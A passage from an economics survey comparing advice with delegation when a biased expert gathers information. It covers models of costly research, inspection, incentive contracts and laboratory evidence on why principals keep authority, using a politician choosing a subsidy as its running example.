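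The expert can be induced to do fewer extra interviews when his effort is hidden than when the decision-maker can see it and threaten to punish him for doing too few. With hidden effort, Argenziano and colleagues prove only that he will do one interview more than n*, and only at some prices. If n* is 1, their result covers prices up to 1/48, but not those between 1/48 and 1/36.

### Which equilibrium will they play?

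Advice has several equilibria where full discretion has one outcome. The differences between them can be larger than the difference between advice and delegation.

| Arrangement | Interviews | Politician's loss | Both parties' losses together |
|---|---|---|---|
| She does the interviews and decides | 2 | 0.060 | 0.104 |
| Full discretion | 2 | 0.044 | 0.104 |
| Advice, in the adviser's favourite equilibrium | 2 | 0.042 | 0.104 |
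| Advice, hidden effort, both expect three interviews | 3 | 0.033 | 0.096 |
| Advice, visible effort, she ignores him unless he does seven | 7 | 0.019 | 0.103 |
| Advice that she ignores | 0 | 0.083 | 0.169 |

*The uniform example with β = 0.05 and c = 0.009. Losses include the price of the interviews for whoever pays it.*

Argenziano and colleagues prove that, if the adviser's bias meets their conditions, he does exactly n* interviews in his favourite equilibrium and reports them all. The decision is more accurate in every other Pareto-efficient equilibrium. So only a gain of β², here 0.0025, does not depend on coordinating on a demanding equilibrium. Larger gains require both parties to expect more research than the adviser would choose for himself. If they end up babbling, she would have done much better to delegate.

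Some of the demanding equilibria also depend on her not believing an adviser who admits he skipped an interview. In the example with one interview, suppose the adviser skips it and says so. If she believed him, she would set 1/2 and he would lose 1/12 + β², slightly less than his total loss if he paid for the interview. He would then always skip it. She would also have good reason to believe him. With a bias of at most 17/210, an adviser who had done the interview would never want to pretend he had not, because he prefers 1/3 to 1/2 after one result and 2/3 to 1/2 after the other.

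The equilibrium survives because, in the theory, the decision maker can interpret an unexpected statement in any way, including as one of the two reports she expected. This is easier to accept when the form of the advice is fixed. Argenziano and colleagues mention equity analysts who rate shares on a five-point scale from "strong sell" to "strong buy", which has no grade for a share that the analyst has not examined. A politician could get the same effect by giving her adviser a form with two boxes.

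She could also commit to permitting only the subsidies 1/3 and 2/3 and let the adviser choose. He would face the same options as when he advises her, so he would do the same interview and make the same choice. Whenever his effort is hidden, she can get the same outcome as advice by letting him choose from a delegation set of the subsidies his advice could lead to, and he does not have to guess how she will interpret him. The best delegation set is therefore never worse for her than advice. Argenziano and colleagues compare advice only with full discretion, and their case for advice matters most to a principal who cannot commit to limits.

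Four interviews would be best if we count both people's losses rather than only hers. Seven is therefore too many, though still a little better than full discretion. Argenziano and colleagues also show that two partners who share the total losses can gain by having one gather the evidence and the other decide. They compare this to law firms, where some lawyers take depositions and do research while others plan the case.

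### Paying for detail

In the interview model, the adviser sometimes learns things he cannot credibly pass on. *Communication with endogenous information acquisition* (Pei, 2015) shows that an adviser can credibly pass on everything he learns if he can choose exactly how much detail to buy. He divides the possible states into groups and pays to learn which group contains the true state. The politician does not see how he divided them, and a coarser division is always available at a lower cost.

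An adviser who can pay less for coarser information tells the politician everything he learns, whatever his bias. If he planned to send the same message for two groups of cases, he could have saved money by not learning to tell them apart, and her decisions would have been the same. The argument requires that she not see what information he chooses to buy, because she might respond differently to his messages if she saw him merge two groups. It does not apply to interviews, because a rough result from eight interviews costs as much as the full result.

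His bias now affects what he buys instead of what he reports. In Pei's version of the uniform example, the price of information is proportional to its value to someone who uses it to make the decision. Let q be the ratio of price to value. Each interval of states then differs in width from the one below it by

4β/(1 − q).

When q is 0, the difference is 4β, as in Crawford and Sobel. As q rises, the difference grows and the advice becomes less precise, until it conveys no information once q reaches 1 − 4β.

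Pei's article does not consider delegation, but the comparison is simple to add. With full discretion and q below 1, information is worth more to the adviser than it costs, so he divides the states as finely as he can and the politician's loss is close to β². Her loss is larger if she only takes his advice, because that advice is less precise than the advice of someone who knows the state for free, and full discretion is better for her than even the more precise advice. When q is above 1, an adviser with full discretion buys no information, and she loses 1/12 + β².

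Pei finds that advice becomes informative again when q is between 1 + 4β and 2. With a bias of 0.05 and a q of 1.8, the adviser finds out whether the state is above 0.625, and she sets the subsidy at about 0.31 or 0.81. Her loss is 0.025, compared with 0.086 under full discretion. He pays 1.8 times what the information is worth to him because an ignorant adviser could obtain only those two subsidies, both far from the 0.55 he would like. Since each benefits from the information, it is worth buying for the two of them together up to a q of 2.

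The high message is the more precise one, which reverses the pattern in Crawford and Sobel. If the adviser moved the boundary down towards the middle, he would get the higher subsidy more often, but he would also learn more from the more even division and so pay more for it. This extra cost keeps him from moving the boundary in the direction of his bias.

As in the interview model, this works only if the politician expects the adviser to do the research and interprets his advice accordingly. The cost of information also affects the choice in the same direction. Full discretion is better when information is cheap enough that the adviser would learn a great deal for his own purposes, and advice can be better when he would learn little or nothing with that discretion.

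### Choosing what to learn about

*Delegated Expertise, Authority, and Communication* (Deimen and Szalay, 2019) gives the adviser two unknown states to study instead of one. Suppose the politician cares about the subsidy scheme's effect on household bills, while the adviser cares about its effect on emissions. Both think the current subsidy is right on present evidence, so there is no constant bias. Once the facts are in, each will want to change it, though not necessarily by the same amount. Their ideal changes have the same variance, σ², and a correlation of ρ.

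The adviser can learn about either ideal as precisely as he likes, at no cost. The politician sees what he studies but not what he finds. With full discretion, he learns his own ideal exactly and carries it out, and she loses 2(1 − ρ)σ² on average. If ρ is 0.8 and σ² is 1, she loses 0.4, compared with 1 if she leaves the subsidy alone.

Suppose the principal keeps the decision and the agent again studies only his own ideal. If he found that his ideal was to raise the subsidy by 1, her best guess about her own ideal would be a rise of 0.8. He would therefore exaggerate, and she would learn only a range that contains his ideal. The harm is greatest for large changes, where the two disagree most.

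He can avoid this by studying something else. In the best equilibrium Deimen and Szalay find, he learns the politician's ideal exactly and his own only roughly. With a correlation of 0.8, the error in what he learns about his own ideal has a variance of 0.45. His best guess about his own ideal then gives equal weight to both findings, and once she hears it, it is also her best guess about hers. If he proposes raising the subsidy by 1, she wants to raise it by 1, so he has no reason to lie and she follows his proposal exactly. Each of them loses (1 − ρ)σ², or 0.2, so her loss is half of what it is under full discretion.

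The adviser would prefer to decide for himself, since he would then lose nothing. But if he has to convince her, he does no worse by staying partly ignorant about what he wants. This result depends on how often large changes turn out to be right. Deimen and Szalay's main case is the Laplace distribution, which makes extreme states more likely than a normal distribution does. In that case he is indifferent between the balanced mixture and studying only his own ideal, and they assume he picks the mixture, which is better for her. If he studied only his own ideal, she would lose 0.47, more than under full discretion. With even heavier tails, he strictly prefers the mixture.

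Deimen and Szalay's *Information, Authority, and Communication in Organizations* (2019) implies that, with thinner tails, an adviser who chose information purely in his own interest would learn only about his own ideal. With heavy tails, the prospect of giving useless advice turns him towards facts that matter to both him and the decision-maker. When his knowledge is fixed, as in their later paper on BP, heavy tails instead make his advice less useful.

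The politician also has to see what the expert studies. Deimen and Szalay's example is an in-house consultant whose employer knows which files he has requested. If the expert could choose in secret, he would have no reason to avoid studying his own ideal, and his advice would be worse. Deimen and Szalay do not let the politician threaten to ignore the expert, and they assume that the two always coordinate on the most informative equilibrium. Their result therefore does not depend on punishment, unlike the strongest result of Argenziano and colleagues.

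In the companion model, a third party such as a firm's headquarters chooses what the adviser learns. If it cares about the adviser and the decision-maker roughly equally, it provides the balanced mixture. The two then want the same decision given what the adviser knows, so it doesn't matter which of them has authority.

*Authority and Specialization under Informational Interdependence* (Habermacher, 2022) studies a firm designing two products that both depend on the same two unknown attributes. Managers can pay to learn about either one. A manager who has studied only one attribute has fewer ways to mislead headquarters, so he is honest over a wider range of disagreements. Giving a subsidiary control of one product makes its partners concentrate on the attribute that matters most for that product and neglect the other, which the rest of the firm could have used. In Deimen and Szalay's model,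 by contrast, specialising in his own ideal makes an expert's advice unreliable.

### Where delegation still wins

A larger bias usually makes advice less credible, but it can also make the adviser work harder. *Optimal delegation with self-interested agents and information acquisition* (Omiya, Tamada and Tsai, 2017) studies a principal and an agent who must choose a project, where the agent can exert effort to learn how promising each one is. If the principal keeps authority, the agent works hardest when he is most biased, whereas if she delegates, he works hardest when his bias is intermediate. She should therefore delegate to an agent with an intermediate bias, but keep authority and consult an agent with a strong bias.

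Argenziano and colleagues recommend almost the reverse, because their case for advice requires a small bias. The difference probably comes from the kind of decision. When the decision is a subsidy that can take any value, a strongly biased adviser can always gain by exaggerating a little. When the choice is among a few separate projects, he may gain a great deal from evidence that overturns the principal's first choice, as Gerardi and Yariv's experts do. Omiya and colleagues add that a self-interested principal may delegate more to relatively unbiased agents, and less to relatively biased ones, than would be best for principal and agent together.

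Payments can also favour delegation. In *Authority, Communication, and Internal Markets*, Foerster and Habermacher (2025) return to an adviser who learns the state for free, and let him name one price for his advice and another for taking over the decision. A price can be negative, meaning he pays the politician. He sets both prices before he learns the state, and they do not depend on what he later says or does. Because he can charge her for whatever she gains, he prefers the arrangement that gives the two of them the most in total, and she accepts it.

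In the uniform example, this is full discretion at every bias for which advice would tell her anything. Above a bias of 0.289 she would rather keep the decision, but the adviser may care enough about it to compensate her. He does so if his concern for the decision, relative to money, is more than

(β² − 1/12)/(β² + 1/12)

times hers. With a bias of 0.3 the threshold is 4 per cent, and with a bias of 0.4 it is 32 per cent. Without payments she would refuse to delegate in both cases and decide with no information at all.

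If the expert can also propose limits on his own discretion, he and the principal never choose advice in this example. When both care equally about the decision and his bias β is below 1, he proposes a cap of 1, while the best cap for her would be 1 − β. He accepts a limit because he must compensate her for the harm his discretion would do, either by paying her or by taking a smaller fee.

Foerster and Habermacher note that advice can instead do better than delegation when the adviser's information is imperfect. In the interview example, with a bias of 0.05 and a price of 0.009, the total loss is 0.104 under full discretion and 0.096 if the adviser does three interviews and reports them. Two people who could pay each other would then prefer advice, provided they could count on reaching that equilibrium.

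| Model | How the adviser learns | What else the result needs | Which arrangement is better for the principal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dessein | He already knows the state | A bias small enough for advice to be informative | Full discretion |
| Argenziano and colleagues, visible effort | He buys interviews, and she sees how many | A small bias; for the largest gains, a believable threat to ignore him | Advice |
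| Argenziano and colleagues, hidden effort | He buys interviews in secret | A smaller bias; for extra research, she must assume he did the expected number | Advice |
| Pei, with delegation added | He secretly buys as much detail as he likes | Information costs less than it is worth to him | Full discretion |
| Pei, with delegation added | He secretly buys as much detail as he likes | Information costs clearly more than it is worth to him, but less than it is worth to both | Advice, if she expects him to do the research |
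| Deimen and Szalay | He chooses what to study, free of charge and in her sight | No disagreement at the start; large changes fairly likely | Advice |
| Omiya and colleagues | He exerts effort to assess projects | An intermediate bias | Delegation |
| Omiya and colleagues | He exerts effort to assess projects | A large bias | Advice |
| Foerster and Habermacher | He already knows the state | Uniform example; he can pay her or charge her | Delegation, unless his bias is large, he cares little about the decision and he cannot offer limits |

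*Advice compared with delegation. Delegation means full discretion, except where Foerster and Habermacher's adviser offers limits. With hidden effort, a principal who can bind herself to a list of permitted decisions never does worse by delegating than by taking advice.*

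## Taking the decision back, inspecting and paying

In most of the models so far, the politician either commits to a list of permitted subsidies or keeps the decision throughout. Once she has delegated, she cannot step in while the adviser is still working, check what he proposes, or pay him according to what he does. Being able to step in can harm her, although it looks useful, and paying him according to what he does would make some limits on his discretion unnecessary.

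### Stepping in before he has finished

Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova (2025), in *Delegation of learning from multiple sources of information*, ask whether a principal gains from the right to interrupt an expert and decide for herself. Suppose the heat-pump scheme would either work or fail, and the only choice is whether to launch it or drop it. The politician and the adviser both want to launch it if it would work and drop it if it would fail, but the adviser gets an extra β from launching and the politician gets an extra β from dropping.

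| | The scheme would work | The scheme would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Launch | 1, 1 + β | −1, −1 + β |
| Drop | −1 + β, −1 | 1 + β, 1 |

*The politician's payoff, followed by the adviser's. The bias β is at most 1.*

The adviser has two sources. One can prove that the scheme would work and the other can prove that it would fail, and at each moment he chooses which to consult. If the proof he is looking for exists, it turns up at a random time, after one unit of time on average. The longer it does not turn up, the more both parties doubt that it exists. The only drawback of research is delay, which reduces both payoffs at a rate r. The politician sees which source he is using and what he finds, but she cannot direct or pay him.

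Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova consider cases where r is at least 1, so that waiting for a proof at least halves its value on average, but is not so high that research is pointless. An adviser left alone then looks for evidence against whatever he thinks more likely. For example, when r = 1 and β = 0.1, he looks for proof that the scheme works if the chance that it does is below 0.468. If no proof arrives, the chance falls, and he drops the scheme at 0.244. Above 0.468 he looks for proof of failure. If none arrives, the chance rises, and he launches at 0.718.

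If the politician did the research herself, she would drop the scheme sooner, when the chance that it works falls to 0.282. If she has the right to step in, she does so at that point. The adviser foresees this, which makes looking for proof that the scheme works less attractive to him. He can avoid the interruption by looking for proof of failure instead, because the chance then rises while he finds nothing, and she has no wish to stop him early. He now does this whenever the chance is above 0.405. Between 0.405 and 0.468, he consults the source she likes less only because she can interrupt him.

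| Chance at the start that the scheme works | Her payoff if he is left alone | Her payoff if she may step in |
|---|---|---|
| 0.26 | 0.571 | 0.580 |
| 0.35 | 0.427 | 0.436 |
| 0.45 | 0.366 | 0.359 |
| 0.55 | 0.351 | 0.351 |

*The politician's expected payoff when r = 1 and β = 0.1.*

By the main theorem, there is a threshold level of bias for every r of at least 1 at which the adviser would look for contrary evidence. If the adviser's bias is below the threshold, the right to step in makes the politician strictly worse off at some starting beliefs and strictly better off at others. At or above the threshold, the right never hurts her and sometimes helps. The threshold is about 0.24 when r is 1, and it falls as delay becomes more harmful.

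A large bias removes the harm because she steps in at a different stage. With a bias of 0.3, she would rather drop the scheme at once than let him look for proof of failure, unless its chance of working is above 0.465. He would start looking at 0.409, so she interrupts him while he is already looking, and his plans at higher chances of success stay the same.

Aghion and Tirole's overloaded principal also gains by not interfering, but in their model this makes the agent work harder, while here it changes where he looks. The harm is small in this example, at most about 0.016, and a politician who knows the starting chance can grant or withhold the right case by case. An electorate that must decide in advance whether to allow referendums cannot do this. It is Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova's example of a principal who must weigh gains on some issues against losses on others.

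The right to step in also matters less when research costs the adviser something, because he gives up sooner on his own. In the example, once research costs him about 0.16 per unit of time, he drops the scheme at least as early as she would, so she has no reason to step in.

### Checking what he proposes

The politician can interrupt the adviser only if she follows his research. She might instead wait for his proposal and pay to check it. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) studies a principal who must choose one of several options. She knows how likely each option is to be good for her, and the agent knows exactly how good each one is. He has his own favourites and may lie. She can inspect any option at a cost, or choose one without inspecting it.

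Suppose there are 100 designs for the scheme. Each has a 1 per cent chance of being worth 1 to her and is otherwise worthless, and inspecting one costs 0.01. Inspecting a design therefore costs as much as the design is worth on average, so on her own she can do no better than pick one blindly, which is worth 0.01. If she inspects only the design the adviser proposes, she gets a good design whenever one exists, which is worth 0.63 on average after the cost of the inspection.

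Hajiaghayi and colleagues build their rule from this kind of proposal. The principal announces a minimum value, net of the inspection cost, and the agent proposes one option. The principal inspects it and accepts it if it meets the minimum. Otherwise she chooses nothing.

Suppose the principal does not know the agent's tastes and sets the standard so that there is a one-half chance that at least one option meets it. When one does, she gets at least the minimum value the standard requires. For each option, there is also at least a one-half chance that no other option meets the standard. If the option itself meets the standard in such a case, the agent has to propose it, and the principal gets everything it is worth above the minimum. Together, these gains come to at least half the average net value of the best option.

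The rule fails when inspection costs more than the options are worth. She should then ignore the agent and choose the option with the highest average value. Hajiaghayi and colleagues prove that, if consulting the agent is free, the better of these two methods gives her at least a third of what the best rule without randomisation could guarantee. If every option costs the same to inspect, some rule guarantees her half. They aim for a fraction because finding the best rule is computationally intractable in general.

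This method cannot guarantee more than a third. Suppose two designs are each worth 100 with probability 0.01 and cost nothing to inspect, while a third is certainly worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. She should inspect the first two and take the third uninspected if neither is worth 100, which yields 2.97 on average. The method instead picks an option worth 1 on average. The guarantee is also weaker if consulting the adviser is costly, falling to a quarter when he costs a quarter of the average net value of the best option.

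The agent in this model learns everything for free. If he had to pay, the effect of inspection on his research would depend on the number of options. With 100 designs, an uninformed agent succeeds 1 per cent of the time and an informed one 63 per cent, so he has a strong reason to learn. With a single design, he could propose it without research and let the principal find out whether it is any good.

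### Paying for results

In a separate literature, the principal can pay the agent according to what he does, and much depends on what the payments can be based on. According to *Contracts for acquiring information* (Clark and Reggiani, 2021), the first study of the best incentives for gathering information was *Delegated Expertise* (Demski and Sappington, 1987). In that paper, pay depends only on the outcome of the agent's decision. The principal cannot see his research, so she rewards outcomes that suggest he did it, and these rewards can distort his decision.

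Clark and Reggiani give an investment example. A safe asset returns 5. A risky one returns 10 if prices rise, which has a probability of 1/3, and 0 if they fall. An adviser can learn which will happen at a cost of c. Choosing correctly every time returns 6.67 on average, compared with 5 from the safe asset, so the information is worth 1.67. The adviser cares only about his pay and his costs, and the investor wants to pay him as little as possible while still getting him to do the research.

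| What pay can depend on | Safe, prices fall | Safe, prices rise | Risky, prices rise | Risky, prices fall | Average pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The decision and the state; he can lose money | 0.5c | −c | 2c | −c | c |
| The decision and the state; he cannot lose money | 1.5c | 0 | 3c | 0 | 2c |
| The return only; he cannot lose money | 1.5c | 1.5c | 4.5c | 0 | 2.5c |

*The cheapest pay that makes the adviser learn the state and choose the right asset.*

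In every row, the agent earns 1.5c more for choosing correctly than for choosing wrongly if prices fall, and 3c more if they rise. The rows differ only in the level of his pay. If he can lose money, the investor charges him for mistakes and pays only for his research. If he cannot, he must earn more than his costs. When pay depends only on the return, she must also pay him for holding the safe asset while prices rise, because she cannot tell from the return that he made a mistake. She would then hire him only if his research cost less than 0.67, although it is worth doing at any cost below 1.67.

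These payments also affect his choice if his research is inconclusive. Suppose he learns only that the chance of a rise is 0.4. Under the last contract, the safe asset pays him 1.5c and the risky one pays him 1.8c on average, so he buys the risky one, although the investor would expect 4 from it and 5 from the safe asset. Lindbeck and Weibull (2017), in *Investment, Rational Inattention, and Delegation*, report that Demski and Sappington found conditions under which this kind of conflict arises and showed that it cannot arise with only two possible outcomes.

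In Lindbeck and Weibull's model, the agent chooses how much to learn before deciding whether to invest. His pay can depend on whether he invests and, if he does, on the return. Even if he is risk-neutral, the best contract combines a salary for not investing with bonuses for good investments and penalties for bad ones. He can lose at most his salary, so a low salary makes him reckless. They find that hiring him is worthwhile only if he can gather information much more cheaply than the investor can.

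### Paying for reports

An adviser who cares about the decision itself, as the politician's adviser does, needs different treatment. Szalay studies the agent who is too risk-averse to respond to bonuses, and also a risk-neutral agent who shares the principal's aims.

If the adviser's pay can depend on both his report and the true state, the principal can deduct her own loss from his salary. In the uniform example, his return from learning then doubles from 1/12 to 1/6, which equals their combined gain. With research costs of κ = 1/12, his chance of success rises from 0.63 to 0.86, the best level for the two of them jointly. This works only if the adviser can afford the deductions and a court can establish the state afterwards.

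If pay can depend only on the report, the politician cannot achieve the jointly best outcome. Suppose she wants the subsidy to equal the state whenever the agent's research succeeds. She must then pay him the same for every state he reports, because otherwise a slight lie could raise his pay while hardly affecting the quality of the decision. She would also like to pay him less when he admits that he has learned nothing, in which case the right subsidy is 1/2. But he could then claim to have found that the state is exactly 1/2 and get the same subsidy with the full payment.

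Szalay's best contract breaks this link by exaggerating the decisions of an informed adviser. If the adviser admits he learned nothing, the subsidy is 1/2 and his pay is low. If he reports a state θ above 1/2, the subsidy is θ + γ(1 − θ), and if he reports one below 1/2, it is θ − γθ, where γ measures the exaggeration. An uninformed adviser who claims a state close to 1/2 now gets more money but a subsidy too far from the middle.

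In the uniform example, when κ is 1/12 and the politician has to compensate the agent for what he loses, the best γ is about 0.135. A report of 0.6 leads to a subsidy of 0.654. No subsidy between 0.43 and 0.57 is available except 1/2. The agent's pay rises with the distance of his report from 1/2, up to 0.034 more than he gets for admitting failure. His research succeeds 72 per cent of the time, and the contract recovers a little over a third of the joint loss caused by his stopping too soon.

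Banning the middle outright would not help the politician at this cost of research. The contract does better because the adviser can still choose 1/2 when he knows nothing, so she does not have to accept a bad guess. Szalay finds that some exaggeration is always worthwhile for this reason. Exaggeration also appears when research always yields a somewhat informative signal, although the jump in the middle then disappears.

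Whitmeyer and Zhang's *Buying Opinions* (2023) lets the agent choose what to learn as well as how much. The principal keeps the decision and can base his pay on his message and the true state. They prove that she can get him to learn anything she likes, short of complete certainty, and to report it honestly. In each state, the difference in pay between two messages has to match what it costs him to make one conclusion more likely than the other. She can then raise or lower all the payments in that state by the same amount. She never needs more messages than there are states.

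If the agent is risk-neutral and can lose money, the principal pays no more than she would if she could watch him work, even if he can learn the state and then leave. When he can leave, the textbook remedy of selling him the whole project for a fixed fee usually fails. In the investment example with c = 1, a fee of 5.67 would leave him with nothing on average. But if he learned that prices would fall, he could earn only 5 from the safe asset, so he would leave rather than pay. The contract in the first row of the table avoids this because he expects a positive payment whatever he learns.

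The principal must pay more for information if the agent is risk-averse, because he has to be exposed to risk before he will learn anything. She must also pay more if he cannot lose money, unless the job he gives up is valuable or she asks him to learn only a little. If he is known to care what she comes to believe, nothing essential changes, because this acts like a change in his research costs.

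Whitmeyer and Zhang acknowledge that few real contracts can depend on the state. Baseball scouts get a bonus if a player they recommended makes the team, and recruiters usually get a share of the salary of anyone the firm hires. In both cases the pay depends on the decision the principal makes after her own check. Whitmeyer and Zhang show by example that she may then be unable to get the agent to learn in some ways, and that she may make worse decisions herself.

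### Paying for what someone else does

In *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion*, a principal pays a mediator to do research, and his pay can depend only on the action of a third party who sees all his findings. The principal never overpays, because the mediator is risk-neutral and can lose money. For any research she can induce, her average payment is his outside option plus the cost of the research, minus whatever he gains from the resulting actions. However, she cannot induce every kind of research.

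Suppose a firm pays a mediator a commission whenever an investor buys the risky asset described above. The investor buys if she thinks prices are at least as likely to rise as to fall. A mediator who cares only about the commission and the cost of his research stops researching once he has just enough evidence to persuade her. When she buys, she thinks the chance of a rise is exactly 1/2. The risky asset is then worth 5 to her, the same as the safe one, so his research is worth nothing to her, however large the commission.

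Delegation does no harm in this model if the principal can induce the mediator to do the research she likes best and his own average gain is the same whatever he discovers. A flat payment is enough if his gain differs from hers by the same amount for every possible finding. That result weighs only her benefit against the cost of the research. By Szalay's standard, which includes both parties' benefits, the same mediator would still do too little research.

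| Model | What pay can depend on | What the principal can get |
|---|---|---|
| Demski and Sappington | The outcome | Research, but sometimes distorted decisions |
| Lindbeck and Weibull | Whether he invests and, if so, the return | Research, but at a premium if he cannot lose money |
| Szalay | The report and the state | The jointly best research and decisions, if he can lose money |
| Szalay | The report only | More research, but exaggerated decisions |
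| Whitmeyer and Zhang | The report and the state | Any learning short of certainty, at no extra cost if he can lose money and is neutral towards risk |
| *Moral Hazard in Delegated Bayesian Persuasion* | A third party's action | Only some kinds of research |

### Which limits would survive pay

The cap on a biased adviser mostly substitutes for payments tied to the subsidy he chooses. Suppose his pay falls by 2β for each unit he adds to the subsidy. In the uniform example, he then chooses θ if he knows the state and 1/2 if he does not, as the politician would. His return from learning is still 1/12. With a bias of 0.1 and κ = 1/12, her loss falls from 0.0407 under full discretion to 0.0307, compared with 0.0330 under the best list of permitted subsidies. She can return the average deduction through a higher salary. If she also has to compensate him for getting subsidies he likes less, she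 should halve the rate, so that he chooses θ + β/2.

The same deduction corrects his guess when his research fails, which is one of the gap's two purposes, but it is not enough to achieve the other, getting him to work harder. If pay can depend on the state, the politician can make him bear her loss and no longer needs a gap. If pay can depend only on his decision or report, a gap remains in Szalay's altered form, with the middle subsidy allowed at low pay and the subsidies on either side of it forbidden.

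Promising not to step in also partly substitutes for pay. In Diamantopoulos and Nikandrova's model, the politician can see which source the adviser is using. If she could pay him to use the one she preferred, she could keep the right to stop him without driving him to the other source.

Other limits would remain because of what the principal does not know or cannot verify. Clark and Reggiani describe Gabriel Carroll's work on a principal who knows only some of the research her agent could do and judges each contract by its worst result. She pays him a share of the output, adjusted for the state, but still restricts the decisions he may take. They also describe Luis Zermeño's finding that, when the state cannot be verified, the best contract usually steers the agent towards decisions that reveal it, even when another decision would be better on the evidence.

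## Evidence from laboratory experiments and organisations

Economists have tested parts of this theory, mostly in laboratories where students play the principal and the agent and earn money based on their choices. The experiments test whether authority makes people search harder for information, and whether principals delegate when doing so would earn them more. In one recent experiment, principals can also limit the agent's options.

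### Authority and effort in a card game

In *The Lure of Authority*, Fehr, Herz and Wilkening (2013) turned Aghion and Tirole's model into a game and ran it and several variants with 504 subjects, mostly students in Zurich. A principal and an agent have to settle on one of 36 cards shown on a screen. One card lies face up and pays each of them 10 points. Of the 35 face-down cards, one is the principal's favourite, one is the agent's, and the other 33 pay nothing. Each player earns 40 points from their own favourite and 35 or 20 from the other player's, depending on the version.

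The principal begins with the right to choose the card and can give it to the agent for that round. Each player then secretly chooses an effort from 0 to 100, which is the percentage chance of learning what every card pays. An effort of e costs 25(e/100)² points, so low effort costs almost nothing and full effort costs 25. The player without authority may recommend a card, and the player with authority picks one. Subjects kept the same role for ten rounds but changed partners.

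In the final step, players behaved almost exactly as the model predicts. Players with authority who had learned the cards chose their own favourite at least 97 per cent of the time, and those who had learned nothing followed the other player's recommendation about 95 per cent of the time. Uninformed superiors thus left real authority to their subordinates, as Aghion and Tirole assume.

| Agent's favourite pays the principal | Principal's favourite pays the agent | Agent's effort in theory, without → with authority | Agent's actual effort, without → with authority |
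|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | 25 → 45 | 23 → 68 |
| 20 | 20 | 25 → 55 | 14 → 68 |
| 35 | 35 | 35 → 45 | 27 → 59 |
| 35 | 20 | 35 → 55 | 17 → 65 |

*The agent's average effort in Fehr and colleagues' four main versions.*

In every version, authority raised the agent's effort by much more than the model predicts. In all but one session, agents stated how hard they would search with and without authority before they knew whether they would have it, so the table mostly compares the same people's choices. In theory, an agent who likes the principal's favourite almost as much as his own should gain less from authority, and his effort did rise less when her favourite paid him 35 than when it paid him 20.

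Part of the difference came from players with authority, who searched harder than would have maximised their earnings, given the effort they expected from the other player. The rest came from players without authority, many of whom made no effort. Agents without authority chose zero effort in 29 to 50 per cent of cases, although raising it from 0 to 5 would have cost them only 0.06 points.

Agents without authority also reacted little to the effort they expected from the principal. In theory, an agent who expects the principal's effort to be 10 points lower should raise his own by 6 points, but the actual difference was 1.6. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a principal gains from being too busy to interfere only because the agent responds by working harder, so she may gain less than the model suggests. This evidence is weaker than the rest because it compares agents who happened to hold different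 expectations.

The experiment could not reveal the complacency that Itoh and Morita describe, because an uninformed player with authority had no better fallback than the 10-point card or the other player's recommendation.

*Delegation and motivation* (Angst and Borowiecki, 2014) reports an experiment with 130 subjects in which agents did not welcome being given the decision and tended to regard it as a burden. The experiment also did not support the hypothesis that people work harder after being given a choice. In Fehr and colleagues' game, whoever has authority gains more from information, so he has a reason to search whether or not he enjoys deciding. Angst and Borowiecki's result casts more doubt on any extra effort beyond what this incentive explains than on the incentive itself.

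### Principals who hold on to authority

In theory, the principal in Fehr and colleagues' experiment should keep authority if the agent's favourite card pays the principal 20 and delegate if it pays the principal 35. Subjects in the principal's role kept authority most of the time in both cases.

| Agent's favourite pays the principal | Principal's favourite pays the agent | Best choice in theory | How often she delegated | Her earnings if she kept authority | Her earnings if she delegated |
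|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 35 | Keep | 16% | 18.3 | 17.6 |
| 20 | 20 | Keep | 14% | 19.0 | 15.0 |
| 35 | 35 | Delegate | 36% | 19.1 | 24.9 |
| 35 | 20 | Delegate | 43% | 18.4 | 26.6 |

*Principals' choices and average earnings, in points per round.*

Principals who delegated when it was the better choice earned 30 per cent more than those who did not in one version, and 45 per cent more in the other. These groups were not randomly chosen, so Fehr and colleagues also asked principals how hard they expected the agent to search with and without authority. Based on these answers, principals who kept authority would have expected to earn more by delegating in 68 per cent of cases in the third version and 92 per cent in the fourth. Even if they had planned to make no effort after delegating, they would have expected to gain in 47 and 75 per cent of cases, respectively.

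Inexperience explains only a little of this. When 32 principals played 50 rounds of a similar game with a larger reward for delegating, their rate of delegation rose at first and then levelled off. In the last 25 rounds they delegated 57 per cent of the time, when they should always have done so.

Fehr and colleagues think that many principals dislike being overruled. A principal is overruled when she delegates, both players learn the cards, and the agent passes over her favourite. She gets the same points as if she had learned nothing and he had chosen the same card. Yet principals were less likely to delegate again after being overruled than after staying uninformed while the agent chose his favourite. In a questionnaire after the 50-round game, principals rated being overruled at 4.6 out of 7 on average, and the same outcome when they had stayed uninformed at 6.0.

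Principals also delegated more often when the agent could not overrule them. They delegated 67 per cent of the time in a version where the player without authority could neither search nor make a recommendation, and 41 per cent of the time in a version where the agent could overrule them, although delegation was in practice more profitable in the second version. The comparison is only suggestive, because just 60 people took part in the two versions and the payoffs also differed.

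Fehr and colleagues favour regret as the explanation. A principal who learns the cards after delegating knows that she could have had her favourite by keeping authority. Subjects also decided whether to accept gambles that could win them 6 francs or lose them between 2 and 7. Principals who turned down more of these gambles delegated less often when they should have delegated. Turning down a gamble can also reflect a dislike of risk or of losses, so the link with regret is indirect.

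The politician does no research of her own, so she would seldom find out that her adviser had passed over the subsidy she wanted. This makes her closer to the principals who could not be overruled, and who delegated two-thirds of the time.

People may also value making a decision beyond what it earns them. Bartling, Fehr and Herz (2014) study this value in *The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights*. In *On the roots of the intrinsic value of decision rights*, Ferreira reports experiments in France and Japan that tried to separate three possible reasons for it: a desire for independence from others, for power and for self-reliance. Subjects in both countries placed a significant value on control, and self-reliance was the only reason with a significant effect. If that is right, a less biased adviser would not fully overcome a principal's reluctance to delegate, since she would still have to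 rely on someone else.

A politician who also values control would give full discretion only if the agent's bias were smaller than the rule β² < e·Var(θ) allows. The experiments do not show how much smaller in general.

### Advice or delegation in the laboratory

Dessein's result that full discretion beats advice whenever advice can be informative applies to an agent who already has the facts. In *Authority and communication in the laboratory*, Lai and Lim (2012) had uninformed principals choose between fully delegating a decision and asking an informed agent for a message. In one game, where delegating was worse for the principal than either honest advice or no information at all, principals almost always kept the decision and agents told the truth.

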